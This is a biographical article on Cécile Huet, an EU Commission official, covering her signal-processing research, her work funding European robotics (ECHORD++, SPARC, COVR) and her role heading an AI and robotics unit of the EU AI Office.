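# Cécile Huet: career at the European Commission, from robotics funding to the EU AI Office

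## Who Cécile Huet is and how she trained

Cécile Huet is an official of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. She heads "Excellence in AI and Robotics", a unit of the EU AI Office, and has worked since 2004 in the Commission team that funds European robotics research. Before that she worked in signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts information from measurements such as radio signals, sound and images.

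The AI Office applies the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and promotes the development and use of AI in Europe, with different units for these jobs. According to EUbusiness, a news service on EU affairs, the Regulation and Compliance unit coordinates enforcement of the Act and contributes to investigations and sanctions, while the AI Safety unit looks for systemic risks in very capable general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots). Huet's unit supports and funds research and development. In *Cécile Huet*, her CiLabs profile for the 2024 Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, she wrote that her unit is "in charge of the EU funding programme" for AI and robotics research.

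A company could therefore apply for a research grant through Huet's unit while another unit of the same office examines its model under the AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their providers and impose sanctions, and these powers have been in full effect since August 2026. The published descriptions of the units do not list any of this work under Huet's. Her unit has a portfolio of projects worth up to €800 million, according to Startup Luxembourg's *Cécile Huet*, a speaker biography for the Luxembourg Venture Days conference.

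The AI Office, where Huet works, is small. The European Commission's official page, *European AI Office*, lists six units and more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament in a 2026 reply that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit.

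### Units, ranks and research budgets

The Commission divides its staff into departments called directorates-general, which correspond roughly to national ministries. A director-general runs each one day to day and reports to a commissioner, the politician responsible for that policy area. Huet's department is DG CNECT (also written DG CONNECT), which covers communications networks, content and technology and includes the AI Office. A directorate-general is made up of directorates, which are made up of units, the basic working teams. Each unit has a short code that shows its place, such as A1 for the first unit of directorate A.

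These codes are a weak guide to who did what, because the Commission reassigns them when it reorganises. Huet's slides for a July 2016 talk in Paris on EU robotics funding, *Robotics in the EU programme* (Huet, 2016), give her title as deputy head of Unit A1, "Robotics and AI". The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of her colleague Panagiotis Kikiras lists him as deputy head of Unit A1, "Excellence in AI and Robotics". That profile must date from 2024 or later because it mentions the AI Office. The unit's name differs between the two sources, and the matching code does not by itself prove that the team continued.

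Outsiders easily confuse the Commission's job titles. A project officer follows funded research projects from the grant agreement, the contract that sets the researchers' work and funding, to the final review. A head of unit leads the team, usually with a deputy. An acting head runs the unit while nobody holds the post permanently. *25 women in robotics you need to know about* (2015), a list on the robotics news site Robohub, has "Project Officer at European Commission" above Huet's entry but then describes her as deputy head of the robotics unit. Both could be true, since a deputy may still follow projects, but someone who read only the heading would place her a rank too low.

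The Commission funds research through framework programmes, the EU's multi-year research budgets. Huet's time at the Commission spans four of them: FP6 (2002–2006), FP7 (2007–2013), Horizon 2020 (2014–2020) and Horizon Europe (2021–2027). The member states and the European Parliament set the total budget and the broad aims. The Commission then writes work programmes, which describe the topics it wants to fund and the sum available for each. Universities, institutes and companies form consortia, usually across several countries, and submit proposals. Outside experts score the proposals, and the Commission signs grant agreements with the best-ranked consortia until the money for the topic runs out.

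A funding unit therefore has most of its influence early, when it helps to draft the topics, because once a call for proposals is open, the experts' scores largely decide which proposals are funded. The programmes also overlap, since a project that starts in the last year of one budget runs for years into the next. A unit may be closing projects from an old programme while starting others and preparing topics for future calls.

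### The doctorate and the papers from Nice

According to the Luxembourg biography, before 2004 Huet earned a doctorate at the University of Nice Sophia Antipolis, held a postdoctoral post at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and then worked in industry in signal processing. Her 2016 slides also have "PhD" after her name. Searches did not turn up her thesis title, the year of her degree, the name of the group she joined in Santa Barbara or her employer in industry.

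From 1995 to 1999 a Cécile Huet published several papers with Joël Le Roux of I3S, a laboratory shared by the university in Nice and the CNRS, France's national research organisation. No source states that she is the Commission official, but she very likely is, since the name, university and field all match. A bibliographic database page headed *Cécile Huet* also lists four of the signal processing papers alongside *Autonomy for underwater robots: a European perspective* (Huet and Mastroddi, 2016), an article on a subject close to the official's work. This listing is some support but not proof, because such databases group papers mainly by author name.

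The papers deal with blind identification, which means working out what an unknown system does to a signal from the system's output alone. The standard case is digital communication, where echoes distort a stream of symbols on its way to the receiver. To correct the distortion, the receiver's designers have to infer the channel's effect without a copy of the original signal.

A linear channel scales the component at each frequency ω by some magnitude and shifts it by some phase, φ(ω). Second-order statistics such as the power spectrum show only the magnitude, because they multiply each component by its own complex conjugate, which has the opposite phase, so the phases cancel. For example, one channel might add half of the previous symbol to each symbol, while another adds the whole previous symbol to half of the current one. The two distort the stream differently, but for a random input their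 power spectra are identical.

The fourth-order spectrum, or trispectrum, combines components at four related frequencies, averaged over many stretches of signal, and here the phases survive. Its own phase, ψ, obeys

ψ(ω₁, ω₂, ω₃) = φ(ω₁) + φ(ω₂) − φ(−ω₃) − φ(ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃),

apart from a possible half turn that the output signal itself reveals. Every measured value of ψ is thus an equation about the unknown φ. The input has to be non-Gaussian, since a Gaussian signal carries no information beyond the second order. Third-order statistics would need less data, but they vanish whenever the signal's probability distribution is symmetric, as Huet, Fuselier and Le Roux (1997), in *Reconstruction d'images dégradées par la turbulence atmosphérique*, pointed out. That paper applied the same mathematics to pictures, using 1,000 images seen through a moving water surface as a stand-in for the atmosphere.

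With N frequencies, ψ has N³ values, which give far more equations than unknowns. Huet and Le Roux proposed two algorithms for using these values in *Some Properties and Algorithms for Fourth Order Spectral Analysis of Complex Signals*, a paper for the 1996 EUSIPCO conference in Trieste. The multiresolution algorithm needs only N of the values. It sets the phase to zero at the sampling frequency and its multiples, gets the phase at the halfway point from a single trispectrum value, and then fills in the quarters, the eighths and so on. The least-squares algorithm finds the φ that best fits all N³ values, or 262,144 values when N is 64.

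Using all the data averages out noise but requires phase unwrapping. A measured angle always lies between −π and π, while a sum of four phases can lie anywhere from −4π to 4π, so the measurement can omit whole turns. The least-squares formula divides these angles, and after division a missing turn causes a real error. The multiresolution algorithm avoids this problem because a missing turn only shifts the recovered signal in time.

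Huet and Le Roux compared the multiresolution and least-squares algorithms in a revised paper under the same title at the ICASSP conference in Munich in 1997. On a simulated channel, they averaged 50,000 sequences for the first and 10,000 for the second. Least squares gave an acceptable result even from a rough trispectrum, provided the unwrapping was correct. They also showed that this method nearly coincides with kurtosis maximization, an established technique that searches for a solution and can stop at a false optimum. Their method uses an explicit formula instead, but it requires unwrapping.

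A harder test the same year showed how serious that drawback could be. In *Factorisation d'un spectre d'ordre quatre et application en identification aveugle*, Huet and Le Roux (1997) worked from only 450 samples, and unwrapping errors spoiled the first reconstruction. They then adjusted the measured trispectrum, over about five rounds, towards one that a linear channel could have produced, and the reconstruction improved markedly. They had no guarantee that the adjustment would always converge on the best answer. Huet and Le Roux (1999) described the method in a twenty-page article in the journal *Signal Processing*, *Linear system blind identification based on fourth order spectral analysis*. *On a condition of higher order spectra factorization* (Le Roux and Huet, 1999), a separate journal article, covered the condition behind the adjustment.

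### Santa Barbara and industry

The database lists no signal processing papers under her name after 1999. She held the Santa Barbara post and the industry job before 2004, but publication dates cannot place them much more exactly, because journals often print work a year or two after it is finished and researchers often publish thesis results from their next job. The conference papers of September 1997 still give the Nice address. If she was still there then, the two jobs together lasted at most about seven years.

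It is also unclear what kind of signals she worked on for her employer. Blind identification is used in telecommunications, radar and astronomy, so we cannot infer a single industry from the papers. None of them is about robots. She moved into robotics from a related field when she joined the Commission's new unit in 2004.

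## From the new robotics unit to deputy head, 2004 to 2021

In 2004 Huet joined a unit that funded research on machines that could perceive their surroundings, learn from them and act with some independence, a field the Commission called "Cognitive Systems and Robotics". A robot that works among people needs many more of these abilities than a factory arm that repeats one movement behind a fence, because it keeps meeting objects and situations that its programmers did not foresee.

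Hans-Georg Stork, an official in the unit, described its programme in a keynote for *Intelligent and Cognitive Systems* (2011), a special issue of the European computing magazine ERCIM News. By then the unit had concluded, or was about to conclude, 75 grant agreements under FP7. Some projects worked on general abilities such as recognising objects, reasoning and planning, and others on how robots navigate, grasp things and stay safe around humans. Applicants had to choose a realistic scenario, such as search and rescue or maintenance, to guide and test their research. Stork wrote that such research has no "final" results. He also wanted more robot makers, most of them small or medium-sized companies, to take part.

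By the end of FP7 in 2013, the EU had put more than €550 million into robotics, according to slides Huet presented in Paris in July 2016. Organisations in Germany received about 27% of it, those in Italy 15% and those in the United Kingdom 12%. In 2016 the unit had more than 100 projects running, with over 700 partners, and was adding new projects worth €70–80 million a year.

The unit changed its name several times. In January 2011 Stork signed as a member of Unit E5, "Cognitive Systems, Interaction, Robotics", in the Information Society and Media directorate-general, the forerunner of DG CNECT. By July 2016 the unit was called "Robotics and AI". *Juha Heikkilä*, Aarhus University's 2018 biography of the head of unit, still gives the name as "Robotics and Artificial Intelligence". By June 2021 "Innovation and Excellence" had been added to the end of the name.

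### Project officer for ECHORD++

Little public evidence survives of what Huet herself did in the unit's first decade. No known FP6 project document names her, and the only FP7 project known to name her is ECHORD++, which helped universities and companies turn robotics research into products. ECHORD++'s *The secret of our success*, a brochure about the project and its predecessor, ECHORD, describes her as "the project officer in charge" but does not give the date she took on the project.

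ECHORD++ began in October 2013. In *5th six-monthly report on experiment progress and on reviews*, Betti, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2017) gave its length as 53 months, so it would have ended in February 2018. The brochure lists it as running until January 2019, so the Commission presumably extended it.

Both projects used cascading funding. In an ordinary project, the members of a consortium spend the grant on their own research. The ECHORD consortium kept only about a fifth of the money. It published open calls, hired independent experts to score the proposals, and passed the rest on to small teams for short "experiments". The two projects received €38.8 million from the EU and funded 83 experiments from more than 500 proposals. Professor Alois Knoll, who coordinated both projects, said the biggest problem was having to turn so many applicants away.

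He also recalled that some member states had feared a loss of control, since the consortium's experts now made choices the Commission used to make. In return, the project took full responsibility for the results. Knoll traced the idea to talks with the Commission that began in July 2007, and he credited two officials, Colette Maloney and Horst Forster. He did not mention Huet. She ran the second project for the Commission, but there is no evidence that she helped invent the method.

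Huet described ECHORD in an interview at the 2018 European Robotics Forum in Tampere, Finland, which the brochure turned into an article about her. She said it was "rare for the Commission to test funding models in this way". The aim, she said, was to attract small and medium-sized companies put off by the usual rules, such as the requirement for three partners from different EU states. Under ECHORD they could run smaller, shorter projects and see results sooner. She also named new companies, products and prototypes as outcomes.

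Given its title, the brochure was unlikely to dwell on failures, and Huet was speaking about a project she had overseen. The claim that the method spread is easier to check, because by 2017 the Commission's own robotics calls required some consortia to pass on at least half of their funding in the same way.

Huet also picked out ECHORD++'s three Robotics Innovation Facilities, laboratories in Bristol, Pisa and Paris where outsiders could try equipment and get technical help. She called them the "proof of concept" for the Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres on which the Commission was spending €500 million. She also picked out a scheme in which public bodies, such as hospitals, that had a common need set a problem for robot developers to solve. She said the Commission would go on exploring the scheme, while Knoll thought this might take some time.

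### When she became deputy head

The date of Huet's promotion has to be inferred from Juha Heikkilä's career. According to *Mr Juha Heikkilä*, a 2016 biography on euagenda.eu, he started in the unit as a project officer, became its deputy head in 2008 and took over as head in May 2014.

The earliest dated evidence of Huet as deputy is the roboticist Sabine Hauert's podcast page *European Robotics with European Robotics Forum, Cécile Huet and Uwe Haass* (Hauert, 2015), published on 3 April 2015. Hauert recorded the interview in mid-March at that year's forum in Vienna. If the unit had one deputy at a time and Huet directly followed Heikkilä, she took the post between May 2014 and the spring of 2015. Both conditions are likely, but no source confirms either.

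The ECHORD++ brochure calls her both deputy head and project officer, so she may well have kept that project after her promotion. That would explain the two titles in Robohub's October 2015 list.

In the podcast she talked about the first robotics projects under Horizon 2020, especially robots that help people, and about how the EU could fund the whole path from research projects to hubs of excellence. *Horizon 2020 earmarks € 98M for new wave of european robotics* (Hauert, 2016) lists the next 21 projects, including a gardening robot that trims hedges and roses, a drone that inspects bridges by touching them, and a neurally controlled prosthetic arm. The 21 projects received €98.7 million in total, an average of about €4.7 million each.

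### SPARC: who decided and who paid

As deputy head, Huet worked within SPARC, a partnership between the Commission and euRobotics, an association of companies and research organisations. The two signed the contract in December 2013 and launched SPARC at a trade fair in Munich in June 2014. In her Paris slides, Huet explained that the Commission wanted the partnership because too few research results were becoming products, companies knew too little about what researchers could offer, and researchers could learn from users' problems.

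The association had an advisory role. Its roughly 25 topic groups, on subjects from farming to robot ethics, wrote two documents, as its secretary-general explained in a talk to French applicants (Haass, 2015, in *The Road to Robotics*). The Strategic Research Agenda set out broad aims, and the Multi-Annual Roadmap, which the groups revised every year, gave the technical detail. The groups used both documents to draft suggestions for calls, and in December 2014 the association's general assembly adopted its recommendations for 2016 and 2017.

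The Commission still decided on the topics and the projects. Partnerships of this type do not organise their own calls, according to *EU industrial leadership gets boost through eight new research partnerships*, a Commission announcement republished by IBB Netzwerk.

At an information day in Brussels in December 2016, Heikkilä told applicants to show which of the roadmap's "step changes" their project would achieve. He also wanted to know how far the project would raise the technology readiness level, which is measured on a nine-point scale that ends with a system proven in real use. Farzam Ranjbaran of the University of Limoges recorded this for the French service that advises applicants (Ranjbaran (2017), in *Compte-rendu de réunion*).

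An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that members of euRobotics could propose priorities and later apply for the money. Huet addressed this in her slides, stating that applicants did not have to be members, that members got no preference in the scoring, and that the association had no part in choosing projects. These rules protect the selection of projects more than the choice of topics, and the same slide presents a say in "future funding directions" as a benefit of joining.

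Joining was cheap for the smallest organisations, though, at €950 a year. Of the 205 members in September 2014, 125 were research organisations and only 69 were companies. Ranjbaran saw a different barrier at the Brussels meeting, where few universities had come to look for partners. He suggested that the organisers find ways to open up groups that had already formed.

SPARC's headline budget was €2.8 billion for 2014 to 2020. The European Commission's *EU launches world's largest civilian robotics programme* (2014) attributes €700 million of this to the EU and €2.1 billion to euRobotics. Researchers could apply only for the EU's share. The rest was what industry was supposed to spend on its own robotics work, and it matches a forecast euRobotics (2013) published when the contract was signed, that each public euro would trigger at least three euros of further investment.

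The €700 million was a maximum. At €70–80 million a year, the unit's calls would have totalled €490–560 million over seven years. To get closer to the maximum, the Commission needed bigger calls or money from elsewhere in Horizon 2020. In 2017 the robotics call grew to €85 million, from €72 million the year before, and the agriculture programme offered another €7 million for farm robots.

### Her advice to applicants

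Huet used part of her Paris talk in July 2016 to correct what she called "myths" about EU grants. She told applicants that they did not need a partner from each corner of Europe, that one partner could take more than 30% of the budget, and that admitting to an earlier rejection would not count against them. Small companies were welcome, but adding one for show did not help, and a consultancy made sense only if it saved money. A follow-up to an earlier project got no advantage and had to show what was new. She said applicants should base every choice on what the project needed.

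She also warned that a proposal was "not a sales brochure". Under Horizon 2020 the Commission did not negotiate the content after selection, so the text the experts scored became the work plan. A good idea with a vague plan would lose marks, and applicants could not fix it later. The experts judged excellence, impact and implementation, and ignored anything beyond page 70. She advised applicants against spending much of the project surveying existing research or listing requirements, since a team with the right expertise should know most of this at the start.

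At the Brussels information day that December she gave a longer version, divided into what works and what does not. According to Ranjbaran's summary, she advised applicants to set ambitious but feasible objectives, be honest about the difficulties and say what they would do if something went wrong. Repeating the call's keywords without further detail would not impress anyone. Ranjbaran thought this advice was among the most useful parts of the day. It was official guidance, so it is better evidence of what the Commission wanted from applicants than of Huet's personal views.

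### From a call to a project: robot safety

In Brussels, Huet also presented one topic from the 2017 calls, "shared facilities for safety certification" (ICT-27-2017 c). It concerned collaborative robots, or cobots, which work next to people without a fence between them. A company that sells a cobot has to show that it is safe, but small companies often lack both the test equipment and a clear idea of which rules apply.

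The work programme set aside €11 million for this topic and suggested projects of €6–11 million. Two projects of the smallest suggested size would have cost €12 million, so in practice the Commission was looking for a single winner. Following ECHORD's example, the winner had to pass at least half of the money on to others, in grants of €50,000 to €100,000. The call opened in December 2016 and closed on 25 April 2017.

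The resulting project, COVR, started in January 2018 under the Danish Technological Institute and was due to last four years. It cost €10.7 million, of which the EU paid up to €10.4 million, according to a copy of the official data in Opendata, web and dolomites' *Being safe around collaborative and versatile robots in shared spaces*. COVR built an online guide where developers answer questions about their robot and what it will do, then get a suitable test procedure. The partners also opened their laboratories for testing and offered advice and courses, according to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects.

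About €5 million went to outside developers. COVR limited each project to €60,000 and nine months, according to its 2018 presentation for applicants, *Being safe around collaborative and versatile robots in shared spaces*. In return, the developers had to try out the guide and report how well it worked. One company COVR helped was GOGOA, whose powered exoskeleton supports the lower back of workers lifting up to 40 kg, according to CORDIS's *Lifting barriers to collaborative robot safety deployment*.

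COVR opened its first call for these small grants in November 2018, two years after Huet had presented the topic in Brussels and almost four years after euRobotics had adopted its recommendations for the 2016–2017 programme. Huet explained the topic to applicants, but no source names her as COVR's project officer.

### "Innovation and Excellence"

Huet's last slides as deputy head, *How is Europe shaping excellence and trust in AI?*, are undated but almost certainly from June 2021. They give her title as deputy head of "Robotics & Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Excellence". On 22 June 2021, the Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a webinar that included a session with the same title as the talk. The agenda, *National AI Strategies in Europe* (2021), lists her among the speakers in that session. The slides have a 2020 copyright notice, but it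 is part of a standard closing page with unfilled placeholders.

The subject had widened considerably since 2016. Huet compared what EU countries were doing about AI, from data sharing and training to ethics oversight bodies, and described how they were using it against COVID-19 and climate change. Robotics was one of seven areas in which the EU hoped to lead, alongside health, farming and transport. She mainly argued that EU money could get countries to "join forces" by linking research centres, test sites and advice hubs that each would otherwise build alone.

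The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI distinguished an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning research and investment, from an "ecosystem of trust", meaning regulation. The new words in the unit's name, "Innovation and Excellence", placed it on the funding side of this division. Huet's unit paid for research and helped companies use the results, while a separate unit under Kilian Gross handled AI policy and coordination. The name probably dates from 2020 or 2021, since it does not appear in the 2018 biography of Heikkilä and the white paper made "excellence" a policy term.

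Heikkilä was still head of the unit at the June webinar, where he gave part of the closing remarks. By 27 October 2021 Huet was acting head, according to her slides for *Robotics in the European AI Strategy* (Huet, 2021). By then she had been deputy head for at least six years.

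## Head of unit and the move into the AI Office, 2021 to 2026

Huet was still acting head on 27 October 2021, but her slides for *Towards a European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*, a talk on 11 May 2022, give her title as head of unit. The Commission therefore made her permanent head between those dates. She had been acting head for less than eleven months, since Heikkilä still led the unit in late June 2021. Searches turned up no formal notice of her appointment or of Heikkilä's next post.

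She also spoke as head of unit at the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body of employers, trade unions and other groups that advises the EU institutions. Her talk was titled "AI-empowered ROBOTS for good and for all, building on Europe strengths and values". The EESC's *Presentations and Statements* page puts each title after its speaker's name, as with "Robotics in Space", which follows the name of a speaker from the European Space Agency. The title directly above Huet's name, "The robotics race and the future of Europe", therefore belongs to Klaus-Dieter Axt of the engineering association EUnited. The page doesn't date her talk, but the unit still had its old name, so she probably gave it before the mid-2024 reorganisation.

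### A partnership shared with AI and data

SPARC covered only robotics, and euRobotics was the Commission's only partner in it. Under Horizon Europe, the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership replaced SPARC, and Startup Luxembourg credits Huet's unit with launching it. The private partner is now Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, so roboticists who once had their own contract with the Commission have to agree on priorities with the AI and data fields.

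Even robotics alone had been hard to unite. Bernd Liepert, who led euRobotics for more than a decade, told van der Hoeven in *Leadership change at euRobotics* that the twelve board members from research and the twelve from industry were like "two groups speaking different languages".

In October 2021 Huet urged roboticists to join Adra and "ensure a strong Robotics participation". She told them to build the next generation of robots with AI and data specialists, and to win over the industries that would use the robots by offering complete solutions to their problems. She also asked for an ambitious but realistic ten-year vision that listed the scientific challenges and barriers to adoption, with a roadmap for overcoming them. Her advice suggests she saw a risk that robotics would become less prominent inside a larger association, though she did not say so.

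Adra, like euRobotics before it, exerts influence by setting priorities. It develops a research strategy, and Huet later wrote that the projects her unit and others funded addressed challenges "as prioritised" in that strategy.

### Excellence and trust

Huet built her October 2021 and May 2022 talks around the white paper's ecosystems of excellence and trust. *Unpacking the path to trust and excellence*, a 2026 Commission research brief by Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues, describes the balance between the two as having shaped EU AI policy throughout.

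On the trust side, she explained the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI into tiers by risk. It would ban a few, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). High-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices, would be legal if the system met certain requirements and passed an assessment before it went on the market. Bots that could pass for a person would need a disclosure, and everything else would face no restrictions. In 2022 Huet added subliminal manipulation to the examples of banned uses and noted that the tiers were "not mutually exclusive". A recruitment chatbot, for instance, could be high-risk and also have to tell applicants that it was a machine.

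The October 2021 talk also covered what this meant for robots. A robot's AI would be high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed approval from an outside body, as some machinery, toys and medical devices do. Software that stops an arm when a person comes too close could fall under this rule. Software that finds the shortest route across a warehouse probably would not, as long as nobody's safety depended on it. The maker of a high-risk system would have to:

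- manage its risks and train it on suitable data
- keep documentation and logs
- give users clear information and a way to oversee the system
- make it accurate, robust and secure.

These charts describe the proposal, which differs from the law now in force. For example, they omit general-purpose models, which the final Act covers and the AI Office supervises. They also show little of Huet's own views, since she set out the Commission's position without judging whether the tiers suited robotics.

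She gave more time to excellence, which she presented as a path "from lab to the market". Horizon Europe paid for research, including networks that link leading laboratories. The Digital Europe programme paid for the later stages: testing facilities, advice hubs for small companies and public bodies, and an online platform of AI tools. A testing facility lets a developer try a nearly finished product in realistic conditions, such as a smart hospital or an experimental farm. The Commission planned five, one each for healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, cities, and edge AI, which runs on the device itself rather than in a data centre.

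In 2022 Huet pointed out that Horizon Europe would also fund technical work to support the regulation, for example on bias, transparency and robustness. This would give companies better methods for meeting the law's requirements.

### From the calls to the 2024 projects

The unit's 2021 call on "robotics cognition" was for research on robots that understand their surroundings better and need less supervision. The 2022 call on "physical intelligence" covered the robot's body, including its speed, energy use and safety around people. Proposals for soft, miniature or reconfigurable designs were welcome. A companion call was for demonstrations in important industries, in extreme environments, or in jobs that are dull, dirty, dangerous or physically exhausting.

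*New Projects in AI, Data and Robotics* (2024), a European Commission brochure with a foreword by Huet, lists the results. Four projects came from the call on physical intelligence and four from the call for demonstrations. The brochure has more than 50 entries under 14 topics, 12 of which carry the partnership's name. Her own unit was funding only some of these projects, since she announced them jointly with units responsible for data, cloud computing, language technology and the internet of things. She did not say which unit was in charge of which project.

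Three of the largest entries are networks of AI laboratories funded through a call for proposals she presented in May 2022. dAIEDGE works on edge AI, and ELIAS on AI for sustainability. ENFIELD, led by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, studies adaptive, energy-efficient, human-centred and trustworthy AI, and applies it to healthcare, energy, manufacturing and space. Its plans include a framework for assessing safety and security risks. All three networks began on 1 September 2023, about ten months after the call was due to close.

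In the foreword, Huet wrote that she was "very proud" of the new projects and that they would all work towards improving society. Most of the projects were only months old, so she was expressing hopes rather than assessing results.

### The AI Office in 2024

The Commission inaugurated the AI Office on 29 May 2024. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024), published on 17 June, names Huet as head of the AI and robotics unit. Lucilla Sioli took charge of the office. Kilian Gross became head of the regulatory unit, Martin Bailey of the unit for AI's "societal benefits" and Małgorzata Nikowska of the unit for innovation and policy coordination. The head of a sixth unit, for health and life sciences, was added later, and the European Cancer Organisation's *Saila Rinne* identifies Rinne in that role.

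For Huet, this was probably more a reorganisation than a new job. Sioli had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, and Gross had already been in charge of AI policy in DG CNECT. Huet continued to lead a unit for AI and robotics, whose name changed from "Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Excellence" to "Excellence in AI and Robotics". Startup Luxembourg's biography treats it as the same unit she joined in 2004.

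Her unit funds AI research and coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to bring generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) into European industry and public services. BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes how the neighbouring units' work differs. Bailey's unit looks for beneficial uses of AI, such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. Nikowska's tracks investment, helps set up AI Factories and supports regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Demur Gaspard*, a profile of the deputy head of Nikowska's unit, that unit also runs the advice hubs and testing facilities that Huet had included in her path to the market. Huet could explain the whole path to an audience, but her own unit dealt mainly with the research end.

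Gross's unit handles regulation, and the AI Safety unit handles the safety of advanced models. The AI Safety unit had no permanent head for the office's first year and a half. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 19 December 2025 that the Commission had filled the post. By July 2026, just before the powers to demand access to models took effect, the unit that would use them had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The director, one level above Huet, is responsible for both research funding and enforcement, according to the IHI's biography *Lucilla Sioli*.

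### What the figures in her biographies count

Huet's biographies mention three large sums, which can't meaningfully be added together, and none of them is her unit's yearly budget.

The unit's portfolio of up to €800 million covers all the multi-year projects running at the same time, and its calls for a single year are much smaller. In spring 2025 Huet listed five upcoming calls on generative AI and robotics, worth €170 million in total. If the unit awarded that much every year and each project lasted four years, its portfolio would be worth about €680 million, so the figure in the biography is plausible.

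The €4 billion is the total investment in the AI Innovation Package, which the Commission announced in January 2024. The "we" in her CiLabs profile ("We announced a 4Bn€ innovation package") must mean the Commission. The package went well beyond research grants and included the AI Factories, which connect supercomputers with start-ups and researchers. Neither biography separates public money from private.

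The close to €700 million for GenAI4EU is part of the €4 billion. Huet's unit coordinates the initiative but does not award all the money, which is spread over several programmes. One of them, the European Innovation Council, backs risky new technologies and had its own €50 million competition for companies developing generative AI.

### Her talks on generative AI

Huet's presentation *GenAI4EU* explained the initiative to applicants for that competition. The slides are undated, but they cite Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness and list a deadline of 12 March 2025, so she most likely spoke between those dates. Funding elsewhere included €50 million for large models that handle new kinds of data and €25 million for an open-source European model that others could adapt.

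Her most specific examples were about robots. A generative model could help a robot predict the outcomes of different actions before choosing one, understand what a person nearby is doing, and learn from its own experience. It could also generate realistic training simulations, which would be especially useful for places where practice is difficult, such as nuclear sites and space. These were possible applications, and she gave no figures on how well any of them worked.

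In spring 2025 Huet gave a talk to the ENFIELD network, *European Way to Artificial Intelligence*, on the AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025. Under the plan, the EU wants to at least triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years and build up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. Her slides list an information day on 13 and 14 May as upcoming, so the talk took place between 9 April and 13 May. She told the researchers that their basic research was "highly relevant" and that their applied work would contribute to the plan.

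Half of the €170 million in her list of calls was for one topic, trustworthy generative AI for robotics and industrial automation, with €40–45 million per project. The rest included €45 million for uses in pharmaceuticals, aerospace and telecoms, and €30 million for better ways of training general-purpose AI.

The smallest research topic on the list was the only one directly about AI risk. It offered €7 million, about 4% of the total, for methods of assessing the capabilities and dangers of general-purpose AI. That was enough for two projects at €3–4 million each. The EU's safety effort is broader than this topic, because the AI Safety unit has its own work and the Commission also asks for trustworthy systems in other calls.

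She subtitled her ENFIELD talk "From Regulation to Investment". In 2021 and 2022 she had spent several slides on the AI Act's tiers and requirements, but by 2025 the Act was only a label in a diagram of the EU's AI policy, and nearly everything else was about funding and infrastructure. This may be because other units of the same office were by then responsible for the law. She does not express a view on AI safety or risk that goes beyond Commission policy in any of her known talks or writings since October 2021.

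### Robotics under the Apply AI Strategy

In October 2025 the Commission launched the Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get more European companies and public bodies to use AI. Nikowska's unit drafted it, but several of its robotics measures rely on Horizon Europe research that Huet's unit funds.

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* page on robotics describes a "European Robotics Catalyst" to bring together developers, researchers and the industries that use robots, with Adra as its base. New qualification centres will test robots' skills in practical settings, starting with a pilot at the manufacturing test facility, planned for early 2026. Research projects will improve how robots handle objects, find their way and interact with people. "Acceleration pipelines" will coordinate funding for one sector at a time, such as precision surgery, from research through testing to use. They respond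 to an old problem, which is that a team that finishes a research project usually has to apply to a different programme for the next stage.

The Commission said the first pipeline would start in 2025 with a project on foundation models for robotics, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many machines and tasks. The money very likely comes from the €85 million topic Huet had presented that spring. Applications closed on 2 October 2025, so the chosen teams are very unlikely to have begun work before 2026.

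### Huet and EU robotics in 2026

On 2 July 2026, Huet's deputy, Panagiotis Kikiras, led a discussion on robotics at the European Parliament with speakers from the chip company NVIDIA and the robot maker Agile Robots, according to the European Internet Forum.

Huet herself attended a larger event there on 2 September. The Italian Institute of Technology's account, *Intelligent robotics as the EU’s next strategic market*, lists her among the guests as head of "Excellence in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics". It was written the next day and is the latest source found that names her. The main discussion was private, and there is no public record of anything she said.

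euROBIN, a network of 31 robotics institutions, organised the event. The network very probably grew out of the 2021 call for a network of robotics laboratories, one of the calls Huet had presented that October. It showed 15 robots, including humanoids meant to help in the home and a four-legged machine that can also roll on wheels. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinates euROBIN, and its *AI-powered robotics in Europe* (2026) predicts that AI-based robotics could become an industry like today's car industry in 10 to 15 years. Speakers at the opening asked for more money and a long-term plan, and pointed out that the robot maker KUKA had passed into Chinese ownership and ABB's robotics business into Japanese ownership. The EU-funded researchers who organised the event stood to gain from a new programme, so their forecast needs some caution.

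The Commission was already considering one. Its announcement of the event, *AI-powered robotics in Europe* (2026), put "a coordinated European initiative" for robotics up for discussion. Bracy's *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* reported that on 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint that called robotics "Europe's next industrial opportunity". The blueprint warned that without European AI for robots, the continent's factories would run on foreign models, and it proposed a mechanism to take robots from first trials to wide use.

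Sioli had made a similar case at the Commission's Apply AI Summit earlier that month. She asked for more investment in research and said that bringing it to market had "historically" been a challenge in Europe. In 2016, Huet had given much the same reason for SPARC.
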